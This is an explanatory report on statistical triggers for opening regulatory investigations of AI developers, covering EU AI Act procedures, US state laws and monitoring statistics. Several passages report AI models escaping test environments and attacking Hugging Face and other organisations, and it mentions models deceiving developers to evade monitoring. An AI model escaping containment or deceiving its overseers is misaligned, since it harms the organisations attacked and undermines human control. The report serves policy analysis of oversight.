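# Statistical Triggers for Investigating AI Developers

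## What it means for a statistic to open an investigation

A statistical trigger is a rule that a regulator will take some action toward an AI developer when a monitored figure differs from its expected value by more than a set amount. The figure might be the rate at which people report incidents, a score on a test of dangerous capabilities, or a measure of how closely the company follows its own safety rules. Regulators of workplaces, medicines and financial markets already use such triggers. For AI developers the idea is still mostly a proposal, and the case for it depends on several separate claims that are easy to confuse.

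A hypothetical company's chatbot has 30 million users. For two years the regulator has received about 60 reports of serious incidents each quarter, or 2 per million users. Then it receives 120 in one quarter. The number of users has barely changed, so the rate is now 4 per million. Under a rule it adopted earlier, the regulator must ask why whenever the rate passes 3 per million, however busy its staff are and whatever they think of the company.

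### The parts of a trigger

The incident rate here is the *indicator*, a figure the regulator tracks for each firm. The 2 per million is the *baseline*, the value the indicator should take when nothing is wrong. The regulator based it on the firm's own past. It could instead have used the firm's peers, and if rival chatbots had a rate of 4 per million, the bad quarter would have looked ordinary. It could also have built a model to predict the rate from factors such as the product's age and what people use it for.

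The *threshold* is how far a figure must depart from the baseline to raise an alert, which here is 50% above it. An *alert* occurs when the figure crosses the threshold, before anyone has looked into the cause. These become a *statistical trigger* when a rule links the alert to a step by the regulator. An agency that watches the same figures on a dashboard without such a rule has alerts but no trigger.

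To get a rate, one divides incidents by *exposure*, the amount of use (miles, users, requests). If the company had doubled its users to 60 million in that quarter, 120 incidents would still have been 2 per million, and no investigation would have opened. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) lists four things that a doubling of reported AI harms could mean: systems fail more often, people report more, detection has improved, or deployment has doubled. Dividing by exposure accounts only for the last of these, and only if the regulator picks the right unit. If each user now sends twice as many requests, the rate per user can double while the rate per request stays flat.

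Suppose the company had only made its reporting button easier to find. The rate really did double, but the product had not become less safe. The alert was a *false positive*, meaning an alert raised when there is no problem of the kind the regulator was looking for. A real problem that raises no alert is a *miss*. The *false positive rate* is the share of problem-free cases that raise an alert. It is easily confused with the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of alerts that reveal a real problem. If real problems are rare, the positive predictive value can be low even when the false positive rate is also low.

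### Other ways an investigation can start

An *event trigger* prompts the regulator to act after a single specified event, such as a death or a theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). It applies however often such events occur, so it needs no baseline. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a trigger of this type, under which an independent board would look for the root cause of any significant AI incident.

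Some harms involve no single event that could trigger an investigation. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, give the example of psychological harm from chatbots, which can be mild in each conversation but spread across a very large population. A rule triggered by any such harm would be triggered permanently, and a rule that required one grave case might not be triggered for years. They therefore propose escalating when the harm's rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally, an approach they borrow from finance and call tolerance-based monitoring. This is the closest existing AI proposal to a statistical trigger, although it leads to international coordination rather than an inquiry into one firm. They keep event triggers for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over a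 model.

The same regulator can respond to both incident rates and single incidents. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates how AI companies, evaluators and regulators interact. Its regulator starts a low, medium or high response when the incident rate reaches 0.05, 0.15 or 0.25, but a critical incident triggers an emergency investigation immediately, whatever the rate.

An investigation can also begin in three other ways, which depend on neither a rate nor a specified event. Random audits select firms by chance, so selection implies nothing about a firm's conduct. Complaints come from people, perhaps users or employees, who believe something is wrong and may know things that no indicator captures. Scheduled inspections take place on dates set in advance.

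In practice, agencies mix these. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, ranks its grounds for inspection in this order: imminent danger, severe injuries and deaths, complaints, referrals from other bodies, and high injury rates. The fifth is a working statistical trigger. Under *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), a directive to its field offices, OSHA lists workplaces for inspection if they have a high rate of injuries that lead to missed workdays, restricted duties or a transfer. It also lists those whose rate was at least twice the national private-sector average in 2022 and rose every year from 2021 to 2023, which compares a workplace with both its peers and its own past. OSHA adds a random sample of workplaces that reported low rates, to check whether their figures are accurate, and another of workplaces that submitted no figures,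 so that employers cannot count on escaping the list by not reporting.

### What the regulator does after an alert

"Investigation" covers steps of very different weight. The lightest is a *desk review*, in which the regulator's staff check the alert using data they already hold, before contacting the firm. In the imagined case, an analyst might find that 45 of the 120 reports are duplicates describing one widely shared episode. That leaves 75 reports, or 2.5 per million, which is below the threshold, so the regulator would close the matter without contacting the firm.

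If the duplicates do not explain the rise, the next step is an *information request*, which asks for or demands documents or answers without opening a formal investigation. The regulator might ask which versions of the model the company released that quarter and whether it had changed its reporting form. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, sent its first such requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. For less serious hazards, and if the person who complained agrees, OSHA may telephone the employer and follow up by fax instead of inspecting the workplace. The employer has five working days to reply in writing, and if the answer is satisfactory, OSHA usually does not inspect.

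In an inspection, officials examine a company's operations firsthand, for example by walking a factory floor. At an AI developer, they could run their own tests on the model, read internal logs or interview engineers. A *formal investigation* is a declared proceeding that can end in orders or fines.

Most systems include points at which an alert can be dropped. In European drug regulation, a "signal" is information suggesting a new link between a medicine and an effect, where the link is likely enough to justify checking. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017), a signal goes through validation, confirmation and then assessment, and officials can drop it at each stage. Confirming a signal does not establish a causal link. The guideline uses the term "refuted signal" for one that passes validation but fails assessment.

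### How far the rule binds

Rules of this kind also differ in how much choice they leave the regulator. Under *automatic opening*, the regulator must take the step whenever there is an alert. OSHA's directive comes close to this. Once a field office has drawn a batch of workplaces from the list, normally between 5 and 50, it must complete the whole batch. But the office sets the batch size according to its resources, and the directive allows some deferrals and deletions, so some discretion remains.

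Under *presumptive opening*, the regulator must either open an investigation or give written reasons for declining. American vehicle-safety law has a similar rule, although a petition triggers it rather than a statistic. Under the U.S. Code, any interested person may petition the Secretary of Transportation to begin a proceeding on a safety order. The Secretary has 120 days to decide, and must then either begin the proceeding promptly or publish the reasons for refusing. How much this constrains the agency depends on which reasons are acceptable. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of agency action on the petition* allows the agency to weigh its resources, its priorities and its chances of success in court. An agency that can decline because it has more urgent work keeps most of its discretion, though it must state that reason publicly.

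Under *discretionary opening*, the statistic is one piece of information among others, and the regulator may act on the alert or ignore it without explaining its decision to anyone.

A rule can set a different degree of compulsion for each step. After the same alert, a regulator might make a desk review automatic, an information request presumptive and a formal investigation discretionary. People who argue about "automatic triggers" may therefore disagree less than they think, since some may have in mind a desk review that takes an analyst an afternoon and others a formal investigation that might make front-page news.

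### The argument for automatic triggers

People want such a rule because regulators are short of staff, come under political pressure, and know less than the developers they oversee. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that wields the AI Office's new powers had 36 people in July 2026. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) predicts more reports of AI risks than supervisors can examine. If that happens, supervisors will select cases by some rule, even if it is unwritten. On political pressure, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises reporting by the *New York Times* that fears about competitiveness have slowed the EU's AI Act. In the United States, staff of the small federal centre that assesses new AI models report to the White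 House, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Developers also have an advantage in information. After two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

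These are motives, and a rule could answer to all of them and still be a bad rule. Stated in full, the argument needs six premises:

1. Some indicators track the harms or breaches that matter.
2. A usable baseline exists for those indicators.
3. A threshold can keep both false positives and misses tolerable.
4. The indicators survive being used: they go on tracking the harm after firms learn that an alert brings the regulator.
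5. Investigation improves conduct by more than it costs.
6. A rule does better than a regulator's judgement at deciding when to open.

If all six hold, the regulator should bind itself to open an inquiry when the indicator crosses the threshold.

A critic of premise 1 says that report counts measure how often people report harm, which may differ from how often harm occurs. Inferring harm from reports requires an assumption about who reports, and *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) works out how strong that assumption must be. The paper examines when a group's share of the reports about a system shows that the group suffers more harm. Its algebra also applies to the customers of one developer among several. Suppose those customers' share of all reports is at least 1.75 times their share of all users, and they file at most 1.25 times as many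 reports per actual harm as the average user does. Then their true rate of harm is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The critic replies that nobody knows whether the 1.25 limit holds. If the real figure were 1.75 or more, the surplus of reports would be compatible with no extra harm.

One objection to Premise 2 is that AI developers have no normal state to depart from. Their products change every few months, so a firm's past offers little basis for comparison. Its peers offer little either, because there are only a handful of *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Gomez and colleagues, who favour monitoring against a baseline, concede that there are still too few recorded AI incidents to set one reliably. They add that developers hold most of the usage data and will in effect choose their own baselines unless that data is collected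 and categories of harm are agreed on first.

The critic objects to premise 3 that any threshold low enough to catch serious problems produces more alerts than a small staff can handle, while any threshold high enough to avoid this misses serious problems. The worst harms may also be too rare to have a measurable rate. What counts as "tolerable" depends on the step that follows an alert, which connects this premise to premise 5. Suppose an inquiry costs *C*, including the firm's costs as well as the regulator's, and yields a benefit *B* only when there is a real problem. Leaving deterrence aside, following up alerts is worthwhile when the positive predictive value times *B* exceeds *C*. If one alert in twenty is genuine, *B* must be more than twenty times *C*. A desk review could easily meet that condition. A formal investigation might not, and a critic of premise 5 doubts that it often would,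 because it takes up engineers' time, damages the reputations of firms that did nothing wrong, and may teach companies to write less down.

Premise 4 raises the problem of *gaming*, which means changing the indicator without changing the conduct it is meant to measure. The imagined company could bring its rate back to 2 per million by reclassifying half its serious incidents as minor ones. The people who file reports can react too. Cebrian and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which supervisors who attend first to experts' reports discourage ordinary users from sending any. One reason to want triggers is that developers hold the information, but they keep that advantage if the indicator comes from their own reports. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that in September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another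 security incident.

One can accept the first five premises and still reject the sixth. Such a critic would give the regulator every indicator but let its staff decide whether to investigate, because they can see that the 120 reports came from one viral episode, or that another company had suspiciously few reports in a quarter. The critic would also doubt that a rule keeps politics out, since a minister who can no longer block an inquiry can still pressure whoever sets the threshold.

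## What sets off an investigation of an AI developer today

The European Union's AI Act gives officials a sequence of powers over frontier developers, from reading a company's incident reports to fining it. At one step, they have two weeks to make a decision. At nearly every other step, they can choose whether to act, and no rate or trend requires them to.

### How a case reaches the AI Office

The first warning should come from the developer. The Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning the potential for large-scale harm. It presumes this risk once a model's training has used more than a set amount of computing power. These companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (Springlex, 2024). A Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines. The first report is due within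 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories must also check news coverage, research papers and incident databases for incidents that other people have noticed.

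What counts as a "serious" incident is less settled for general-purpose models than for the "high-risk" AI systems that the Act regulates separately. The Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems lists four outcomes that make an incident serious, including a death and the irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, the draft does not address the separate duty on providers of general-purpose models.

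A company that builds its product on another developer's model can also complain to the AI Office that the developer has broken the rules. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the channel for these complaints. The Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers too, as Mätzler notes.

The Act also provides for a scientific panel. The European Commission describes its 60 members as independent experts, most of them academics. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. The alert depends on the experts' judgement, not a numerical threshold, and needs the votes of a simple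 majority of the members (at least 31).

A 2025 implementing regulation, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025), gives the AI Office two weeks to decide whether to launch one of the measures in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. If it decides against, it must close the alert. In effect, the office must do a desk review but can choose whether to take any heavier step. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and if officials require more information from the panel, the alert counts as incomplete until they get it. Article 19 does not require officials to publish their reasons for closing an alert, whereas American vehicle-safety officials must publish theirs when they refuse a petition.

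If a third of its members agree, the panel can also take the lesser step of asking the Commission to send a developer an information request, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission may decline.

### From an information request to a fine

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may ask a developer for any information it needs to assess whether the company complies with the Act, without waiting for the panel or an incident report. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. The company must answer a request, which has to mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the other powers as dependent on this one, because officials cannot tell whether a developer is meeting its obligations without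 reliable information about its model.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may test the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows such tests to investigate systemic risk, "in particular" after a qualified alert. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials to demand access to everything the company's own employees can reach, including the model weights, and to have the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators did.

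*Article 93* sets out remedies. The European Commission may ask a developer to comply with its duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission may make binding before it drops the matter. Article 94 gives developers procedural rights and does not add to the Commission's powers.

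The 2026 regulation, in force from 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, covers formal investigations. The Commission "may" open proceedings that can lead to a fine. It can request information and evaluate models without opening proceedings, and in an urgent case it can also keep a model off the market before opening them if it finds an apparent breach. Opening proceedings therefore adds little to the Commission's powers except the ability to fine, at least in law. Once proceedings are open, the Commission must give the company at least 21 days to reply in writing to its preliminary findings, and it must close the case by a formal decision if it finds no grounds for a fine.

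Someone could automate any of several quite different steps in this procedure. If an information request were automatic, for example, the company would have to answer or risk a fine, but the Commission could still stop there.

### The first cases

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first developers to face these powers over specific incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face. The breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI used only internally, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company said the models were trying to complete cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

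When OpenAI made its disclosure, the AI Office could not yet enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It gained that power on 2 August, three weeks before its requests of 24 August, which it titled "Simple request for information". According to Mätzler, it asked companies whose models carry systemic risk additional questions about the set of duties that includes incident reporting.

On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about models escaping their developers' control. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the panel that the first requests had gone to the providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered, among other things, whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that she discussed the requests again in a speech in Dublin on 14 October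 and also mentioned external evaluation and monitoring how people use the models. She did not name the companies.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to Constantin's summary of the report, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient before it sent its requests. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

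On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could begin that month or slip to January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. The Commission had opened neither investigation by 6 December, when Stanciuc wrote.

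None of the formal channels is known to have started these cases. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, lists the October meeting but no qualified alert. Officials chose to pursue OpenAI's case after the company published a blog post.

More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission still had not decided whether to open a formal investigation into a model that broke into another company. An advocate of binding rules could criticize this delay. The Commission can fairly reply that its powers began only in August and that it was collecting documents in the meantime. A rule could have forced an information request on 2 August, but it could not have made the evidence ready for a formal case.

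### Whether the Act covers testing

Both incidents also happened during tests, and lawyers argued in October that an exemption in the Act puts these tests out of the AI Office's reach. Article 2(8), as quoted by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on models before their release. According to Recital 25, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's site, the exemption exists because the law should respect the freedom of science and should not undermine research.

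People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives this reading some support, since it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use, according to the text on Springlex. The Commission's announcement that enforcement had started, reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists loss of control among the risks those developers must address.

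Apollo Research argues for a wide reading on other grounds, saying the Act could apply once a company puts a system to use internally, or once people in the EU use its output. That argument would help the Commission apply the Act to a model that a developer's staff use for their daily work. It would help less with a cybersecurity test, which looks like the "testing" listed in the exemption.

The exemption may also apply differently to the two OpenAI models, because it covers activity before a model reaches the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when OpenAI ran the test, the exemption may not cover that test. The case for exempting the research model is stronger.

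Any future trigger would have the same problem. A regulator could track how often models escape from test environments and set a sensible threshold, but still have no power to investigate when the rate passed it.

### State laws in the United States

American states have written their own reporting rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

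- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- harm results from a "catastrophic risk", which the statute sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

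The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports that developers send, but the statute does not require it to investigate them. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of the statute, such as a failure to report, but having an incident is not in itself a violation.

These definitions are hard to meet. Neither of the summer incidents is known to have injured anyone, so a loss of control on that scale would not meet the third definition. The fourth would apply only if the models had deceived their developers, and lawyers could dispute whether a cybersecurity test is "designed to elicit" a break-in at another company.

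SB 53 requires some regular reporting. Large developers must send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. From 2027, the Office must also publish an anonymised yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. With enough incidents, a regulator could build an indicator from these yearly reports, but the statute sets no baseline or threshold for one.

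New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation of the law. Illinois SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Those audits come closest to a guaranteed examination, because they happen every year regardless of how the developer has performed.

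### A proposal that starts from the developer's own claims

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a different definition of an incident for a US federal regime. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. The argument would rest on specific claims, each with evidence, and any event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident.

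One such claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert find and exploit software weaknesses in a realistic setting. If the model did help such a person do this, the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the event, even if no damage followed. Ortega wants to catch near misses, as incident regimes in nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens do. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, examine the model to find the cause, and require all relevant developers, including those that had no incident, to improve their safeguards. It would be allowed, but not required, to investigate.

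The definition covers far more events than California's because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. Its weakness is that the developer writes the claims, so a company that promises little in its national security case will have few events that count against it, unless the agency insists on precise claims. Ortega also limits the proposal to publicly released models, though he notes that developers could in principle write cases for internal use too.

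A rule based on a rate could fit into Ortega's regime more easily than into the others. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards block all but 1 in 10,000 requests for help with a cyberattack. A month in which 5 in 10,000 got through would weaken the claim, and the developer would have to report it. The national security case would already contain the expected rate and the permitted departure from it. Ortega does not propose such a rule, and it would only inform the agency, without requiring it to open an inquiry.

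### Why a rate would have missed the summer incidents

No rule in force makes a regulator's action depend on a rate or a trend. Action is triggered by single events or left to officials, who can act on whatever worries them. The EU could add a statistical trigger without new legislation, at least for a desk review. The scientific panel could agree to vote on a qualified alert whenever the rate of serious incidents at a developer passed a certain level. A majority of the panel would still have to support each alert. The AI Office would then have two weeks to review it and decide how to respond.

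Such a rule would not have flagged the Hugging Face incident. If the imaginary chatbot company had its usual 60 reports in a quarter plus one of a model breaking into another firm, its rate would rise only from 2 per million to 2.03, far below the threshold. The regulator could give grave incidents more weight, but this one would have to count as at least 31 ordinary reports to raise an alert. With a weight that large, the rule would be a more complicated version of an event trigger.

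The number of users is also the wrong measure of exposure for an accident in a test; the number of test runs would be better. Even then, if escapes into other organisations' systems have never happened before, the baseline is zero and the first escape is already the disaster the regulator wanted to prevent. With an event trigger, someone would at least have asked questions the next day.

A statistic might have helped earlier, though. Axios reported that OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the breach. If such signs are common enough to count, a regulator could watch for a rise in them. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests of its agents each month and normally records 5 attempts to reach a system that is off limits. If it recorded 20 in a month, the regulator would have reason to call the developer, even if every attempt had failed. But the developer holds those records, and the EU and California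 rules on reporting serious incidents do not cover routine counts of failed attempts. The regulator would have to obtain the figures itself, and in the EU it would have to win the argument about testing before it could demand them.

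## How often an alarm is wrong: baselines, thresholds and base rates

An incident count can double by chance, and a product can become twice as dangerous while its count still looks normal. How often each happens depends mostly on the usual number of incidents.

A hypothetical developer sells an AI agent to companies and averages 4 serious incidents a quarter. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the quarterly count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The probability of exactly x incidents is e^(−λ) λ^x / x!, where λ is the average. Some quarters will have 2 incidents and some will have 7, even though the agent has not changed.

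The regulator decides to raise an alert at 9 or more. While the average stays at 4, the count gets that high in about 2.1% of quarters, or roughly once in 12 years. But if the agent becomes twice as dangerous and the average rises to 8, the count reaches 9 in only 41% of quarters. In any one quarter, the regulator will probably miss the change. Moving the threshold improves one figure and worsens the other:

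| Alert at | False positive rate (average still 4) | Chance of catching a doubling (average now 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 11% | 69% |
| 8 or more | 5% | 55% |
| 9 or more | 2.1% | 41% |
| 12 or more | 0.09% | 11% |

A larger developer with 40 incidents a quarter doesn't have this difficulty. An alert at 54 or more incidents has the same false positive rate of about 2%, and it catches a doubling to 80 more than 99% of the time. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its average, so chance moves a count of 4 by about 2, or half its size, and a count of 40 by about 6, or less than a sixth.

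A regulator can get larger counts by counting over a whole year, but it would then learn of a problem later. It can also pool several developers, but then it would not know whose problem it was. If it includes less serious incidents, it would be tracking something that matters less.

### Adding up evidence over several quarters

A test of one quarter ignores the quarters before it. Three successive counts of 8 would each fall short of the threshold, though together they are strong evidence that something has changed. A *cumulative-sum chart* keeps a running score instead:

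S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t ln(λ1/λ0) − (λ1 − λ0))

Here x_t is the count in quarter t, λ0 is the baseline average, and λ1 is the raised average that the regulator wants to detect. Each quarter's contribution to the score is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of that count if the average were λ1 divided by its probability if the average were λ0. With averages of 4 and 8, the contribution is 0.693 × x_t − 4, so a count of 5 or fewer lowers the score and a count of 6 or more raises it. The score can't fall below zero, so a developer's good years can't offset a later bad one.

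This is how the chart would run over seven invented quarters, with an alert when the score passes 3:

| Quarter | Incidents | Contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1.23 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | +0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 3 | −1.92 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | +0.85 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 8 | +1.55 | 2.40 |
| 6 | 6 | +0.16 | 2.56 |
| 7 | 8 | +1.55 | 4.10 |

The chart raises an alert in quarter 7. The single-quarter test would have raised none, because no count reached 9.

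Statisticians compare such charts by their average run length, the average time until an alert. When nothing is wrong, this chart raises a false positive about once every 26 years, less than half as often as the single-quarter test. After a doubling, it takes 2.8 quarters on average to raise an alert, about a month longer than the single-quarter test's 2.5. If the regulator lowered the alert line to 2.3, the chart would be about as fast as the single-quarter test and only slightly less prone to false positives.

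The chart also reacts more slowly to a sudden jump. If ten incidents occur in one quarter after a quiet spell, the score rises from 0 to 2.93, just short of an alert, while the single-quarter test would react at once. A regulator could run both, but it would then get the false positives of both.

### Looking at the same data repeatedly

The cumulative-sum chart is a form of *sequential testing*, in which an analyst checks the evidence as it arrives instead of waiting for a fixed amount. Sequential tests need their own thresholds because each extra check is another opportunity for a false alarm.

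*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the size of this effect for medical trials that compare two treatments. If the treatments are equally good, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a difference. If the researchers repeat the test as patients accumulate and stop at the first significant result, that chance rises to 14% with 5 tests, 19% with 10 and 25% with 20. With unlimited tests it reaches 100%.

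If a regulator checked a developer's year-to-date total every quarter against a 5% significance threshold, its false positive rate over the year would be about 13%. Pocock's remedy is to use a stricter threshold for each check, and with four checks, a threshold of 1.8% keeps the overall rate at about 5%.

That works if the number of checks is fixed in advance. A regulator that plans to monitor a developer indefinitely will eventually get a false positive, whatever threshold it picks, so it does better to decide how many years, on average, should pass between false positives.

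Incident counts also change after the regulator has looked at them. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, study this problem in vaccine safety, where later checks may show that a recorded event happened at another time or not at all. In their example, 4 adverse events follow a vaccination, and all 4 fall in a risk period that would be expected to contain a third of them by chance. The probability of that is 1.2%, low enough to raise an alert. If one event turns out to belong outside the risk period, the probability of a result at least that extreme rises to 11%, and the alert should not have been raised. They suggest estimating in advance how many events might later drop out and setting a threshold strict enough to allow for them. A regulator counting AI incidents needs the same allowance for reports that turn out to be duplicates.

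### When real problems are rare

The chance that an alert is genuine depends on the test's error rates and on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are truly bad.

Suppose a regulator checks 1,000 cases, of which 20 (2%) are bad. Its test detects 80% of the bad cases and has a false positive rate of 5%. It will raise 16 correct alerts and 49 false ones (5% of the 980 good cases). Only 16 of the 65 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of about 25%.

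Cutting the false positive rate to 1%, with detection unchanged, would raise the positive predictive value to 62%. Checking only cases that are already suspicious, such as developers that have just released a much more capable model, would also raise it. If 10% of those cases were bad, the original test would have a positive predictive value of 64%. At a base rate of 2%, the agent company's threshold of 9 has a positive predictive value of 28%, little better than the original test, because it produces fewer false positives but also detects fewer real problems.

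If 25% of alerts reflect a real problem, following them up is still worthwhile when the benefit of finding one exceeds about four times the cost of an inquiry. But an alert alone is poor grounds for publicly announcing that a company is under suspicion.

### Thousands of tests

A regulator that checked 20 indicators at each of ten AI developers every month would run 2,400 tests a year. Even if every firm behaved perfectly, a false positive rate of 1% would produce an average of 24 alerts a year, and a rate of 0.1% would produce 2.4. These averages hold even if the indicators move together, but several alerts would then tend to arrive about the same firm in the same month. Officials could easily mistake them for independent evidence against the firm.

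England's healthcare regulator faced this problem on a far larger scale. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that could run around 200,000 cumulative-sum charts at once, covering about 1,200 groups of patients at 160 hospital trusts. With so many charts, some false alerts are certain, so the system aims to keep the *false discovery rate*, the share of alerts that are false, below 10%.

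The usual method ranks the month's results from lowest to highest *p-value*, the probability of a figure at least that extreme if nothing has changed. With 200 tests a month and a 10% limit, the cutoff is 0.05% for the lowest p-value, 0.1% for the second lowest and 0.5% for the tenth lowest. The regulator follows up every result down to the last one that meets its cutoff. If many firms have problems at once, the threshold loosens, because each extra alert is then more likely to be genuine.

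Spiegelhalter and colleagues admit that a threshold that moves with the data is hard to justify to a general audience. The method usually gave a threshold near 0.1%, so they fixed it there, and the system produced about 30 hospital mortality alerts a quarter. An AI regulator would have even more reason to prefer a fixed threshold, since a developer could reasonably complain if its rivals' results determined whether its own triggered an alert.

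Strict thresholds make real problems harder to detect. In the discussion printed with the paper, Ian Hunt pointed out that the more tests a regulator runs at a given error rate, the less able it is to detect such problems. For the agent company, a false positive rate near 0.1% requires a threshold of 12 incidents, which catches a doubling in only 11% of quarters. Hunt recommends grouping related indicators and dropping those unlikely to reveal anything serious. This would probably help an AI regulator more than any refinement of the threshold, because five well-chosen indicators need only a quarter of the tests that 20 do.

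### What to compare a developer with

So far we have treated the agent company's baseline of 4 as known. A real regulator would have to estimate it from the firm's own history, data on its peers or a model.

A firm's own history is the most natural baseline, but it is usually too short. If the agent company had 32 incidents in its first eight quarters, the estimated average would be 4 a quarter, but a true average as high as 5.4 would also be consistent with the data. At 5.4, a threshold of 9 would produce false positives in almost 10% of quarters, instead of the 2.1% expected at an average of 4. *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* (Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues, 2026) cites a recommendation of at least 200 periods of baseline data for a cumulative-sum chart, which would take 50 years to collect quarterly, and shows that even this is too few when events are rare.

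One way to reduce false alarms is to set the alert line as if the true average were at the top of the range that the data allow. This was tested on travellers returning with chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, using a three-year baseline for each of 86 countries. The ordinary chart raised 26 alerts, 14 of which matched known outbreaks. The cautious chart raised 10, of which 9 matched. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that matched a known outbreak, rose from 54% to 90%, but the cautious chart raised five fewer matching alerts.

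One lucky year can also make a short history misleading. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe an English hospital trust that had 37 infections with the drug-resistant bacterium MRSA in one year and 23 in the next. The government based the trust's reduction targets on the 23. The trust then had 40, 41 and 38 infections, and it missed its target in three years out of four. The low count was mostly luck, and the trust had probably not become worse afterwards.

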